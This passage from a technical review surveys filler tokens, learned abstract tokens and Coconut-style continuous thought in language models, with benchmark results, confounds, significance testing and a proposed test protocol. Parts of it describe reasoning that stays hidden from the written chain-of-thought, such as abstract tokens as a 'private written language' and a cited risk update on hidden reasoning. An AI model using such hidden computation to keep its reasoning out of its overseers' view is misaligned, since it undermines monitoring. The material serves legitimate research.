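These tokens work more like a private written language than like filler in the strict sense. A sequence of 128 tokens, each chosen from a set of 64, can carry up to 768 bits of information. Like written words, the chosen tokens also let the model pass a result from its last layer back to its first.

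Training starts with random sequences of the new tokens, placed between an ordinary written solution and the answer. The new tokens can draw on the written solution, but the answer can draw only on the question and the new tokens, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through those tokens. The model is then trained to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce sequences that lead to good answers, as scored by another language model.

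On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with abstract tokens and 92.6% with ordinary written reasoning after similar training. With abstract tokens, it generated 144 tokens per question instead of 1,671. In a later test on the same problems, shuffling the abstract tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. The model evidently relied on their order, though accuracy may have dropped partly because the shuffled sequences were unlike any it had seen in training.

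The study is less informative about real filler. The model scored 82.4% on MATH-500 before finetuning and 78.6% after finetuning with pause tokens. Ramji and colleagues take this as further evidence that pauses don't help without pause pretraining. But the original model generated 1,205 tokens per question, enough for written reasoning, while the pause model used 142, of which up to 128 were pauses. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of adding pauses from the effect of losing the written reasoning.

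Written text also complicates the results for abstract tokens on harder problems. On AIME'25, a difficult maths competition, the model scored 24.4% with abstract tokens, close to the 25.6% it reached with ordinary written reasoning. But it generated 3,438 tokens on average, and at most 128 of them could be abstract, so more than 3,300 must have been ordinary text, in which the model could reason in words.

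### Training on answers alone in a large model

Both of the 2026 methods for adding extra tokens to already trained models used written solutions as a guide. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, could learn to use filler without written solutions. They trained all of its parameters with reinforcement learning. For each problem, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, the model generated filler and then an answer, and it earned a reward only if the answer was exactly right. The training didn't reward the filler directly, but filler that made correct answers more likely could still become more common.

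On multiplication, the model developed a strong preference within about 30 training steps for words from the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. On arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, its preferences were still shifting late in training. Before training, supplied NATO words had raised multiplication accuracy by 2.9 points. After training, they lowered it by 1.7 points, while supplied counting raised it by 2.0.

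Training also raised the model's multiplication accuracy without filler from 42.0% to 66.5% when the prompt contained no worked examples. But it didn't produce a lasting benefit from filler. In a test on 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers supplied as filler and 73.30% when it generated the random numbers itself. Differences this small could easily be chance. The test used only random numbers as filler, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from counting, which had looked like the most helpful filler after training.

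Baherwani and colleagues also tried supervised finetuning, training Qwen3-235B to imitate filler and answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a model that does benefit from filler. They varied the type of filler, trained on either the whole output or only the answer, and used either all problems or only those that Opus had solved with filler. In every version, Qwen3-235B became more accurate, but it was equally accurate without the filler. Baherwani and colleagues explain that Opus does the useful computation in its hidden states, and the filler in its output contains no trace of that computation for another model to copy.

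These failures fit the results with small models, where dots and a final answer weren't enough to teach 3SUM. Pause pretraining is harder to fit into this pattern, because it worked even though Goyal and colleagues gave their model no worked steps for the pauses. It may have worked because pretraining gives the model a target at every ordinary word, over billions of words, instead of one answer per problem. Ordinary pretraining provides just as many targets, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helps several open-weight models that had no filler training. Large models may therefore learn to use filler in a way that these finetuning experiments failed to reproduce.

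## Prompting tests of filler tokens on released models

A prompting test uses a released model with no further training. The experimenter puts filler between the question and the answer, tells the model not to write out any working, and checks whether it gets more answers right than it does without filler. Tests in 2023 found almost no benefit, but tests since late 2025 have found clear gains in several large models. The size of the gain depends heavily on the model and the task.

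### Mostly negative results in 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to act as a helpful assistant, with dots in place of its written reasoning. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects including school science, algebra and logic. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any set. On two sets, accuracy fell slightly as the row of dots got longer, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

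Most of these sets left little room for a gain, though. Even full written reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six of them, and it lowered accuracy on a seventh. It made a large difference only on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. The failure of the dots on AQuA is therefore the most informative result, because working before answering clearly helped the model there. But algebra problems often need steps in a fixed order, and filler can't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence.

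GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed no benefit from filler tokens in other tests from 2023. In some of these tests the model had to write the filler itself, for example by counting to 20, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often skipped a number. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, did rise by about 10 points, and a second prompt gave a similar gain. But GPT-4 showed no clear improvement at adding numbers, finding greatest common divisors or working with quadratic sequences.

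GPT-4's results don't fit the theory well. We would have expected filler to help more with finding greatest common divisors than with school maths problems, because a model could test many possible divisors in parallel, while a school maths problem usually has to be solved step by step.

### Gains in newer models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in December 2025 that recent models benefit from filler without any special training. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, he found this in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A three-hop question links three facts, for example by asking for the capital of the country where a novel's author was born. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on his three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens before the answer.

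Baherwani and colleagues note that Greenblatt also got gains by repeating the question instead of adding filler. A repeated question isn't strictly filler.

Two papers from July 2026 then tested filler tokens on more models and tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* focuses on a few open-weight models, whose internal states anyone can inspect, while Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models from several companies.

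Both papers use much the same prompt. It starts with an instruction to answer immediately, without explanation. Several worked examples follow, usually five in *Reading Between the Dots* and ten in the comparison of 13 models. Each example contains a question, the filler and the correct answer, which shows the model that it should give only the answer, right after the filler. One example is a question about the age at which Søren Kierkegaard died plus 96, followed by ten dots and the answer, 138. The prompt ends with the real question, the same filler and the word "Answer:", which the model then continues. For comparison, the experimenters run the same prompt without the filler in either the examples or the question.

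Models don't always follow the instruction to answer immediately, and any written reasoning would spoil the test. Baherwani and colleagues therefore put the filler and the word "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, so that the model can only continue with the answer. Some companies don't let users prefill replies, which makes the results for their models less reliable.

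### Facts, letters and equations

*Reading Between the Dots* reports results on four tasks for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models available by mid-2025, and on two of those tasks for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – | – |
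| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, what is 2·cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

For one-fact addition, the researchers first asked the model for each fact on its own and dropped any it got wrong more than once in four tries. A wrong answer therefore usually means the model knew the fact but failed to use it in the sum.

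The equations require no outside knowledge. Each problem defines several variables with nonsense names, some of which are irrelevant to the question. In the example, the model has to start from 50 and compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Kimi K2 did much worse than DeepSeek V3 on the original problems, so it got an easier version with smaller numbers. Its 18% and DeepSeek's 31% are therefore not comparable, but each model's own gain is still a fair measure of the effect of filler.

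Filler helps a lot with equations even though each step needs the result of the one before. The chain has only four steps, and both models have about 60 layers. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the problems without filler, so it could evidently fit the whole calculation into one forward pass some of the time. Extra positions may have helped it pick out the right variables or carry out the same steps more reliably, neither of which requires a longer chain.

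DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact addition is much smaller, at 3 points. When the filler was a count, 135 of 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, so about 90 must have changed from right to wrong to leave a net gain of about 3 points. Filler evidently harms some answers as well as improving others, and on this task the two effects nearly cancel out.

The researchers tried several kinds and lengths of filler, and the Kimi K2.5 figures are for the combination that did best. Picking the best of several settings tends to exaggerate a gain, but that can't explain the results on equations, because DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 improved significantly at every filler length.

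Kimi K2.5 also differs from the other two models because its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to reason in writing. To get an immediate answer, the researchers put an empty reasoning section at the start of its reply. On two-fact addition, filler helped it about as much as it helped Kimi K2, so training a model to write out its reasoning doesn't seem to remove its ability to use filler.

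Not every large model has this ability. Qwen 3 480B, which has a similar design, improved from 43% to 47% on letter position and not at all on addition. *The Temporal Residual* (2026), which adds a feedback connection to existing models, found that models finetuned in the usual way made no use of filler.

### The amount of filler

On these tasks, accuracy rises as the filler gets longer, then levels off and eventually declines. DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% on one-fact addition with anywhere from 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. On two-fact addition, its 3-point gain in the table came with 50 dots, and Kimi K2's 8-point gain came with counting to 50.

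These lengths count dots and numbers, not the model's tokens. A dot takes one token, but a number such as "5" takes two, one of them for the space. Counting to 50 therefore gives the model about twice as many extra positions as 50 dots, so comparing dots with numbers at the same nominal length is partly a comparison of different amounts of computation.

We would expect the rise if the model can do a little more useful computation at each added position. The theory does not predict a decline, since a model could in principle ignore positions it doesn't need. Lanham and colleagues explained the small drops in 2023 by saying that such text is unfamiliar to the model, which may also be true here.

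The number of worked examples in the prompt also affects how much filler helps. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication with 100 tokens of filler and averaged the results over 17 kinds of filler. The gain was 0.9 points with no worked examples, 1.6 with two, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. The differences are small, but a test with one fixed prompt can miss a benefit that appears with another.

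### Filler that the model writes itself

In most of these tests, the experimenter supplies the filler and the model reads all of it in one pass. If the benefit depended on this setup, a model working on its own would not benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* therefore reports a test in which Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler before solving the equations. Its accuracy was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. Counting may have helped more than dots partly because numbers take up more tokens.

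Kimi K2.5 followed the required format in 71% of 1,300 attempts. It skipped the dots and answered immediately in 21%, wrote the wrong number of dots in 7%, and reasoned in words in 1%. The accuracy figures include only attempts in the right format. If the model was more likely to skip the dots on certain problems, the three scores come from slightly different sets of problems, which could make the gain look larger or smaller than it was.

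Baherwani and colleagues used the ordinary word "pause", repeated many times, as filler, rather than the learned pause tokens of earlier experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with filler supplied to it and filler it wrote itself. On multiplication, it scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with supplied filler and 82.0% with its own. On arithmetic, the scores were 45.8%, 52.5% and 53.5%.

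The small advantage for self-written filler could easily be due to chance. We also have no strong reason to expect a large advantage, because writing the filler adds no serial depth. In both papers, worked examples showed the model what filler to write, so we can't tell from these results whether a model would write filler unprompted.

### Thirteen models compared

Baherwani and colleagues gave each model the same 1,000 problems on each of two tasks. The first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. They chose four digits because, without written working, most models can multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time but find five-digit numbers too hard. The second task was to evaluate a nested expression with five to seven operations, including multiplication, whole-number division and remainders, on numbers between −99 and 99. The filler was a count from 1 to 100,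 which takes about 200 tokens.

The table shows nine of the 13 models, all from 2025 or the first half of 2026, with accuracy before and after adding filler.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
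| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained at least 10 points on both tasks. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.7, which are not in the table, gained 5.7 and 4.3 points on multiplication and almost nothing on arithmetic. GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on arithmetic and lost 2.3 on multiplication. With 1,000 problems, changes of that size may well be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is inflated because the model often wrote out its reasoning and the researchers had to discard those answers.

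Uplift in percentage points understates the effect of filler on models that already do well. Opus 4.5's 10-point gain on multiplication removed about a third of its errors. Kimi K2.5 gained 3 points, but it had been wrong only 8% of the time, so filler removed nearly two fifths of its errors. Without filler, GPT-5.5 can already solve almost all of these problems immediately, and Qwen3.5-397B can solve almost all of the multiplication problems. This leaves little room for improvement, so we can't tell from their results whether filler would help either model with harder problems.

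GPT-5.5's scores also show that such tests quickly go out of date. Testing a stronger model would require harder problems. A search in October 2026 found no filler-token results for models released since mid-2026.

Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. Most researchers can use these models only through an outside service, and the service's set-up can change the scores a great deal. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it scored 90.6% on multiplication and 0.9% on arithmetic, compared with 99.3% and 18.9% through a service. Each model's scores with and without filler came from the same set-up, so this problem affects the measured gain from filler less than it affects any ranking of the models.

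None of the seven open-weight models clearly improved on arithmetic with filler, but four improved on multiplication. Filler may help only when a model already has some ability at the task. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, gained nothing from any kind of filler when it was solving less than 1% of the arithmetic problems. Low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5, and of the two only Sonnet improved.

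Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting in an earlier test, but every kind of filler helped it on a third task, which was to count the variables that a short piece of code assigns. That task was too easy for most of the other models to allow a comparison. Baherwani and colleagues also report that filler helped Opus 4.5 meet a simple hidden condition on its answers without making it worse at multiplication.

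### One model, two results

Both papers tested Kimi K2.5. Filler tokens raised its accuracy by 15 points on systems of equations in one paper, but its accuracy on nested arithmetic stayed at about 23% in the other. In both tests, the model could not reason in writing and had plenty of room to improve.

Differences between the tasks might explain this. Solving a system of equations takes four short steps, and the multiplications are by very small numbers. The arithmetic problems have more and harder steps, which can include multiplying two two-digit numbers or finding a remainder. If a calculation of that length doesn't fit into one forward pass, extra positions can't help. The equations also include irrelevant variables, and the model could split the search for the right ones across many positions.

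DeepSeek's models show a similar pattern. With filler tokens, V3 gained 30 points on equations, while the later V3.2 gained nothing on arithmetic but 7 points on multiplication. Much of long multiplication can be done in parallel, because a model can multiply each pair of digits separately before adding up the results.

But the prompts differed too. One had five worked examples and the other ten, the filler lengths differed, and one group put the filler in the user's message while the other put it in the model's reply. Neither group tried the other's task with its own prompt, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the tasks. Filler can also help some models with the arithmetic, since Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on the same problems. Opus 4.5 may have more layers than Kimi K2.5 or use them better, but Anthropic doesn't publish its design.

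### Filler against written reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues state that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems, but their comparison of models includes no scores for written reasoning. The remaining errors give some idea of the gap. With filler, DeepSeek V3 still got 39% of the equations wrong, though each takes only four lines of easy arithmetic on paper, and Opus 4.5 still got 43% of the nested expressions wrong.

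The 2023 test by Lanham and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning directly, but on a model that couldn't use filler. Written reasoning added 15 points on AQuA and dots added nothing. The closest figures for a model that does use extra positions come from the memory blocks described earlier, which required special training and gave Llama-3.2-3B less than half the gain of written reasoning on GSM8K. A released model without such training might get an even smaller share of the benefit of written reasoning, but nobody has published that comparison for the tasks in the two 2026 papers.

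In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly said it believed that the model, like other recent Claude models, benefits "to a limited extent" from filler such as "1 2 3", but it gave no figures. It considers this kind of hidden reasoning much weaker than ordinary written reasoning, because nearly all the work has to happen in parallel. Anthropic also reported that when Mythos Preview writes out its reasoning, it can solve maths problems that would take a person much longer than those it can solve when it has to answer at once.

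Filler costs less to run than written reasoning because a model reads supplied filler in a single pass. Baherwani and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to train models to use filler better. If developers succeed, results from models without such training will underestimate what filler can do.

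## Ruling out other causes of a gain from filler

A model can score higher with filler without using the extra tokens for useful computation. It may have reasoned in words despite being told not to, or picked up a hint from the prompt, or the gain may be due to chance. Experimenters can check these explanations by changing one feature of the test at a time, because each would produce different results.

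### Models that reason anyway

Baherwani and colleagues discard outputs in which a model reasons in words despite being told not to. But models do this more often on hard problems, so the remaining answers come from an easier set of questions.

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, of which a model gets 80% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 20% right, so its accuracy is 50%. With filler in the prompt, the model reasons in words on 150 of the easy questions and 450 of the hard ones, and the experimenter discards those outputs. That leaves 350 easy questions with 280 right answers and 50 hard questions with 10, so the score is 290 out of 400, or 72.5%. Filler seems to add 22.5 points, although the model is no better at either kind of question.

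Selection also inflated the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic. When the prompt told the model to write out a count as filler, it reasoned in words in 61% of its outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. When Baherwani and colleagues prefilled the word "Answer:", it reasoned in fewer than 1% of outputs and scored 57% to 58%. It scored 45.8% without filler, so selection accounted for a little under half of the apparent 22-point gain, and 11 or 12 points remained with the prefill.

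Anthropic's service doesn't allow prefilling for Opus 4.6, and the model reasoned in about 90% of outputs when asked to write a count as filler. Excluding those outputs leaves very few answers behind its 30-point gain on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. Baherwani and colleagues describe their margins of error as 95% intervals, but the margins match a single standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of answers. If they are standard errors, roughly 400 of 1,000 answers remained without filler and only about 80 with it, so the two scores come from very different sets of questions.

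The same calculation suggests that nearly all of Opus 4.6's multiplication answers remained both with and without filler, which makes its 7-point gain much more believable. GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on arithmetic looks less believable, because about half of its answers seem to have dropped out with filler and almost none without it.

An experimenter who can't start the model's reply could limit the comparison to questions that remained in both conditions. This is fairer, but it provides little evidence about hard questions if those are the ones on which the model keeps reasoning.

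### A hint in the prompt

Many filler prompts explain what the filler is for. Greenblatt (2025), *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told the model that a count would follow the problem to give it extra space to process the question. The model might respond to that sentence rather than to the count, for instance by treating the question as one that needs more care. After a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt varied the sentence and the filler separately, testing Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems.

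| What the prompt tells the model | Actual filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about filler | None | 45.2% |
| Filler will give it extra space | None | 45.8% |
| Nothing about filler | Count to 300 | 50.4% |
| Filler will give it extra space | Count to 300 | 51.1% |
| "Distractor" tokens will follow | Count to 300 | 51.1% |

The count raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points with or without the explanation, and the explanation alone barely changed it. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result with the repeated word "pause". Removing the hint changed Opus 4.5's accuracy from 80.7% to 80.8% on multiplication and from 52.5% to 51.7% on arithmetic.

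These prompts still contain worked examples with filler, and the examples might themselves act as a hint. *Reading Between the Dots* replies that its examples have the same structure in every filler condition, while the gain varies with the kind of filler, its length and its position. This rules out a hint from the structure alone, but some kinds of filler could still give a better hint than others.

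### Filler before the question

Moving the filler in front of the question is a better test. It keeps the tokens and the length the same, but the model can no longer use the filler positions to work on the question, because a transformer's computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones.

Repeating the word "pause" before the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication by 1.6 points, while repeating it after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points. On arithmetic, accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the filler before the question and rose by 6.7 with it after. Both 1.6-point changes are small enough to be chance. *Reading Between the Dots* also reports no gain on its tasks from filler before the question.

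This is good evidence against a general benefit from a longer prompt. But moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer, which might matter even if the model computes nothing about the question at the filler tokens. One multiplication test supports this concern, because Qwen3-235B kept its gain when the experimenters stopped the filler from attending to anything before it.

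Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, found gains from filler before the question. They put a row of slashes between the general instructions and a maths problem and tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy over five runs rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there was fewer than two extra problems per run. The length of the row also affected the results, and choosing a length because it scores well can exaggerate a gain.

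They explain the gains by what the slashes do to the question's own tokens. Suppose a word in the question divides its attention 50%, 30% and 20% among three earlier tokens, and the slashes now take a tenth of the total. The three shares fall to 45%, 27% and 18%. All the slashes contribute nearly the same value vector, so the output of attention becomes

new output = λ × old output + shift

with λ = 0.9 in this case and the same small shift from every slash. In the first layer's feed-forward part, this leaves fewer of the internal numbers close to zero. Shi and colleagues then pushed near-zero numbers outward directly, without adding any tokens, and report similar improvements.

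If this explanation is right, meaningless tokens can improve answers without doing any computation of their own. It doesn't carry over easily to filler after the question, though, because filler there can't change how the model processes the question's own tokens. Filler in the worked examples comes before the real question and could have such an effect, but the prompts with filler at the front also have filler in their worked examples, and they show no clear gain.

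### Which tokens make up the filler

If only the number of extra positions mattered, any filler of the same length should help equally. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, animals, US states, lorem ipsum placeholder text and random tokens. They made each sequence about the same number of tokens long.

Opus 4.5 comes fairly close to this prediction. On Greenblatt's competition problems, it scored 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum, compared with 45% without filler. In the test of 17 kinds of filler, nearly all helped and none hurt performance, although random tokens helped only with arithmetic, not multiplication.

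Qwen3-235B was far more sensitive. Without worked examples in the prompt, random numbers and digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication. With five or ten examples, the kinds of filler that had done the most harm gave the largest gains, and those that had helped most did worst. Examples also made the choice of filler matter less. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the gain across the 17 kinds fell from 5.2 points without examples to 1.2 points with ten.

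Perhaps the model treats random numbers as part of the problem until the examples show that they are irrelevant, but nobody has tested this explanation. An experimenter who tried only random numbers as filler could have concluded either that filler helps Qwen3-235B or that it harms it, depending on the number of examples in the prompt.

The order of the tokens can also matter. In *Reading Between the Dots*, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower on one-fact addition when the count or alphabet used as filler was scrambled. Ordered filler raised its accuracy by about 18 points, and scrambled filler by roughly 8. Both versions contain the same symbols and fill about the same number of positions, so the extra positions can't explain the whole gain. Either an ordered sequence is easier for the model to compute with, or a scrambled one distracts it.

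Filler can also change how a model formats its answer. A severe case occurred when Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines with ten worked examples of multiplication and 100 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.6% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 92.1% |
| Dots | 92.0% |
| Counting | 89.2% |
| Prime numbers | 80.6% |
| The word "pause" | 11.7% |
| Animals, fruits or NATO words | 0.0% |

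The model could still multiply, but after a list of animals it produced long outputs instead of a single number. Replacing as little as a quarter of a Fibonacci sequence with animal names made the outputs so long that the server timed out.

If a model sometimes formats its answers badly without filler, adding filler could raise its score by making it follow the examples more closely, even though its calculations are no better. Experimenters can check for this by counting unusable answers separately from wrong numbers.

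Format trouble might also explain a strange result in Greenblatt's post. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with counting filler, although filler raised its accuracy on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. Greenblatt doesn't give a cause for the drop. In a later comparison by Baherwani and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, gained nearly 11 points with filler on the same kind of arithmetic problems.

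### Repeating the question

Repeating the question also lengthens the prompt, but unlike filler, a second copy carries information. Every word in it can attend to the whole first copy, so the model can use the end of the question when it processes the beginning.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models in February and March 2025. They told the models not to reason and compared one copy of the prompt with two. Two copies did significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse in none. As expected, multiple-choice questions gained more when the options came first, because the model then reads them before the question. The largest gains came on tasks that the researchers had designed to benefit from repetition. On one, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50 and put the question at the end, Gemini 2.0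 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

As a control, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy of the prompt with an equal length of dots, and accuracy did not improve. So the gain came from the content of the second copy and not just from the added length. The test is less informative about filler in general, because the prompt included an instruction to ignore the dots and no worked examples with filler, and the models tested are now old.

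Repetition doesn't always help. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated the question but not the rest of the prompt on three question-answering datasets and found no effect.

Greenblatt compared repetition and filler on the same problems. Opus 4.5 gained 6 points on competition maths with either one. Qwen3-235B rose from 31.6% to 35.8% when the prompt contained the problem five times, but only to 32.7% with filler, which could be chance. GPT-5.2's arithmetic score rose from 25.0% to 33.3% with ten copies of the problem, but only to 26.2% with filler. A gain from repetition therefore isn't evidence that a model can use meaningless tokens. Repetition also adds token positions, so an experimenter needs a filler prompt of the same length to separate the effect of repeating the problem from the effect of the extra positions.

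### Chance

Experimenters usually give the model the same questions with and without filler, so they can see which answers changed. This is much more informative than comparing only the two totals. Suppose a model gets 450 of 1,000 questions right without filler. With filler, 100 of its wrong answers become right and 60 of its right answers become wrong, so its accuracy rises from 45% to 49%.

The other 840 questions have the same result both times and tell us nothing about the difference. If filler had no effect, we would expect the 160 changes to split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

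χ² = (100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 10

This value gives p ≈ 0.002, the probability of a split at least this uneven if filler makes no difference. A test that ignores the pairing treats 45% and 49% as scores on two separate sets of 1,000 questions. Because one set could be easier by chance, that test gives p ≈ 0.07, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

A paired test can give a much smaller p-value than an unpaired test on the same data. Opus 4.5's rise from 45.2% to 51.0% on Greenblatt's 907 competition problems has p ≈ 0.0000004 in a paired test and about 0.013 in an unpaired one. Paired tests can also detect small gains. For DeepSeek V3's gain of about 3 points on two-fact addition, McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.0005.

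A low p-value means less when the experimenters have tried many kinds of filler. With 17 useless kinds and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 17 tests the threshold becomes about 0.003, and the invented result above would still pass. The correction also applies when many models are tested. The comparison of 13 models on two tasks involves 26 tests, so the threshold falls to about 0.002.

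We can apply this roughly to the open-weight models that appeared to improve on multiplication, using an unpaired test on the published percentages. The gains of DeepSeek V3.2 (p ≈ 0.0002) and Llama 4 Maverick (p ≈ 0.0015) pass the stricter threshold, but those of Kimi K2.5 (p ≈ 0.005) and GLM-4.7 (p ≈ 0.04) don't. A paired test might well bring Kimi K2.5 under the threshold, but GLM-4.7's 4-point gain needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

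Bonferroni's correction doesn't help with an unlucky baseline. If the model does badly by chance on its only run without filler, all 17 kinds of filler will look better than they are. Scores vary between runs because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.1% in one of Greenblatt's runs without filler or repetition and 46.1% in another. An experimenter can reduce this problem by averaging several baseline runs. Baherwani and colleagues instead give more weight to effects that recur across models and prompts than to any single comparison, which guards against both lucky scores with filler and unlucky baselines.

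### A protocol for prompting tests

A sound test of whether filler helps a released model would go roughly as follows.

1. Choose the kind and length of filler on one set of questions, and keep a fresh set for the real test. Use the same model version and the same service throughout.
2. Put "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply so that it can't reason in words first. If the service doesn't allow this, report how many outputs contained reasoning in each condition, and treat any gain as doubtful if the numbers are large or differ much.
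3. Give the model the same questions with no filler, with filler after the question, and with the same filler before it. Add a prompt that promises filler but contains none.
4. Try a second kind of filler with the same number of tokens, and a different number of worked examples. If repetition is of interest, test it separately.
5. Count unusable answers separately from wrong ones, and keep both in the total.
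6. Run the baseline more than once. Count how many answers filler turned right and how many it turned wrong, apply McNemar's test, and correct for every comparison made, including the ones that failed.

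## Continuous thought: the Coconut method and its results

Coconut lets a language model switch between writing text and a latent mode, in which its hidden states, called continuous thoughts, take the place of words. Adding this mode requires almost no change to the model. Training is harder because there are no known examples of good continuous thoughts for the model to imitate.

### How the model runs

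When a trained Coconut model is given a question, the software adds a special marker after it to start latent mode. The final hidden state at the marker becomes the first thought, and the software feeds each thought back into the model to produce the next. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model writes text as usual.

The model's last normalisation layer has already rescaled each hidden state, which keeps its numbers from growing too large. Hao and colleagues tried two ways of ending latent mode, either using a small classifier after each thought to determine whether to stop, or stopping after a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so the researchers mostly used a fixed number.

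### The staged curriculum

Coconut learns from problems with written solutions, which training gradually takes away. In stage 0, the model learns to write out the full solution. In stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, where c is the number of thoughts per step. Hao and colleagues used c = 2 for school maths problems. For our sum, (7 + 5) × 4 − 9, the stages look like this:

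| Stage | Between the question and the answer | Text that the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 + 5 = 12; 12 × 4 = 48; 48 − 9 = 39 | All three equations, then 39 |
| 1 | 2 thoughts; 12 × 4 = 48; 48 − 9 = 39 | The last two equations, then 39 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts; 48 − 9 = 39 | The last equation, then 39 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts | 39 |

Some problems need more than three steps, so an extra stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes any remaining written steps. A five-step problem, for example, goes from two written steps to none in this stage.

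The model needs these training stages. When Hao and colleagues trained it with six continuous thoughts and no written steps from the start, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer directly. Pfau and colleagues had similarly found that models need specific training to use dots.

### What the training rewards

At stage k, the training loss is

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, thoughts, earlier remaining text)

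The training loss is a sum over the tokens of the remaining reasoning steps and the answer. It excludes the question and the continuous thoughts, so training improves a thought only through its effect on the text that follows.

In stage 1, the first thing to predict is the 12 in "12 × 4 = 48", so encoding 12 in the two thoughts would help lower the loss. In stage 2, the remaining text starts with 48. The model could still compute 12 first, but it could also add 7 × 4 = 28 and 5 × 4 = 20, and the loss would be the same. By stage 3, any computation that leads to 39 would satisfy the loss. The model could even compute the answer without using the thoughts, in the columns that follow them.

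Some later papers describe the objective differently. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, describes stage k as learning to compress the first k steps into a hidden state. A trained model may do that, but the loss doesn't require it. Hao and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because the model might find a better representation than the written step.

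### Why training is slow

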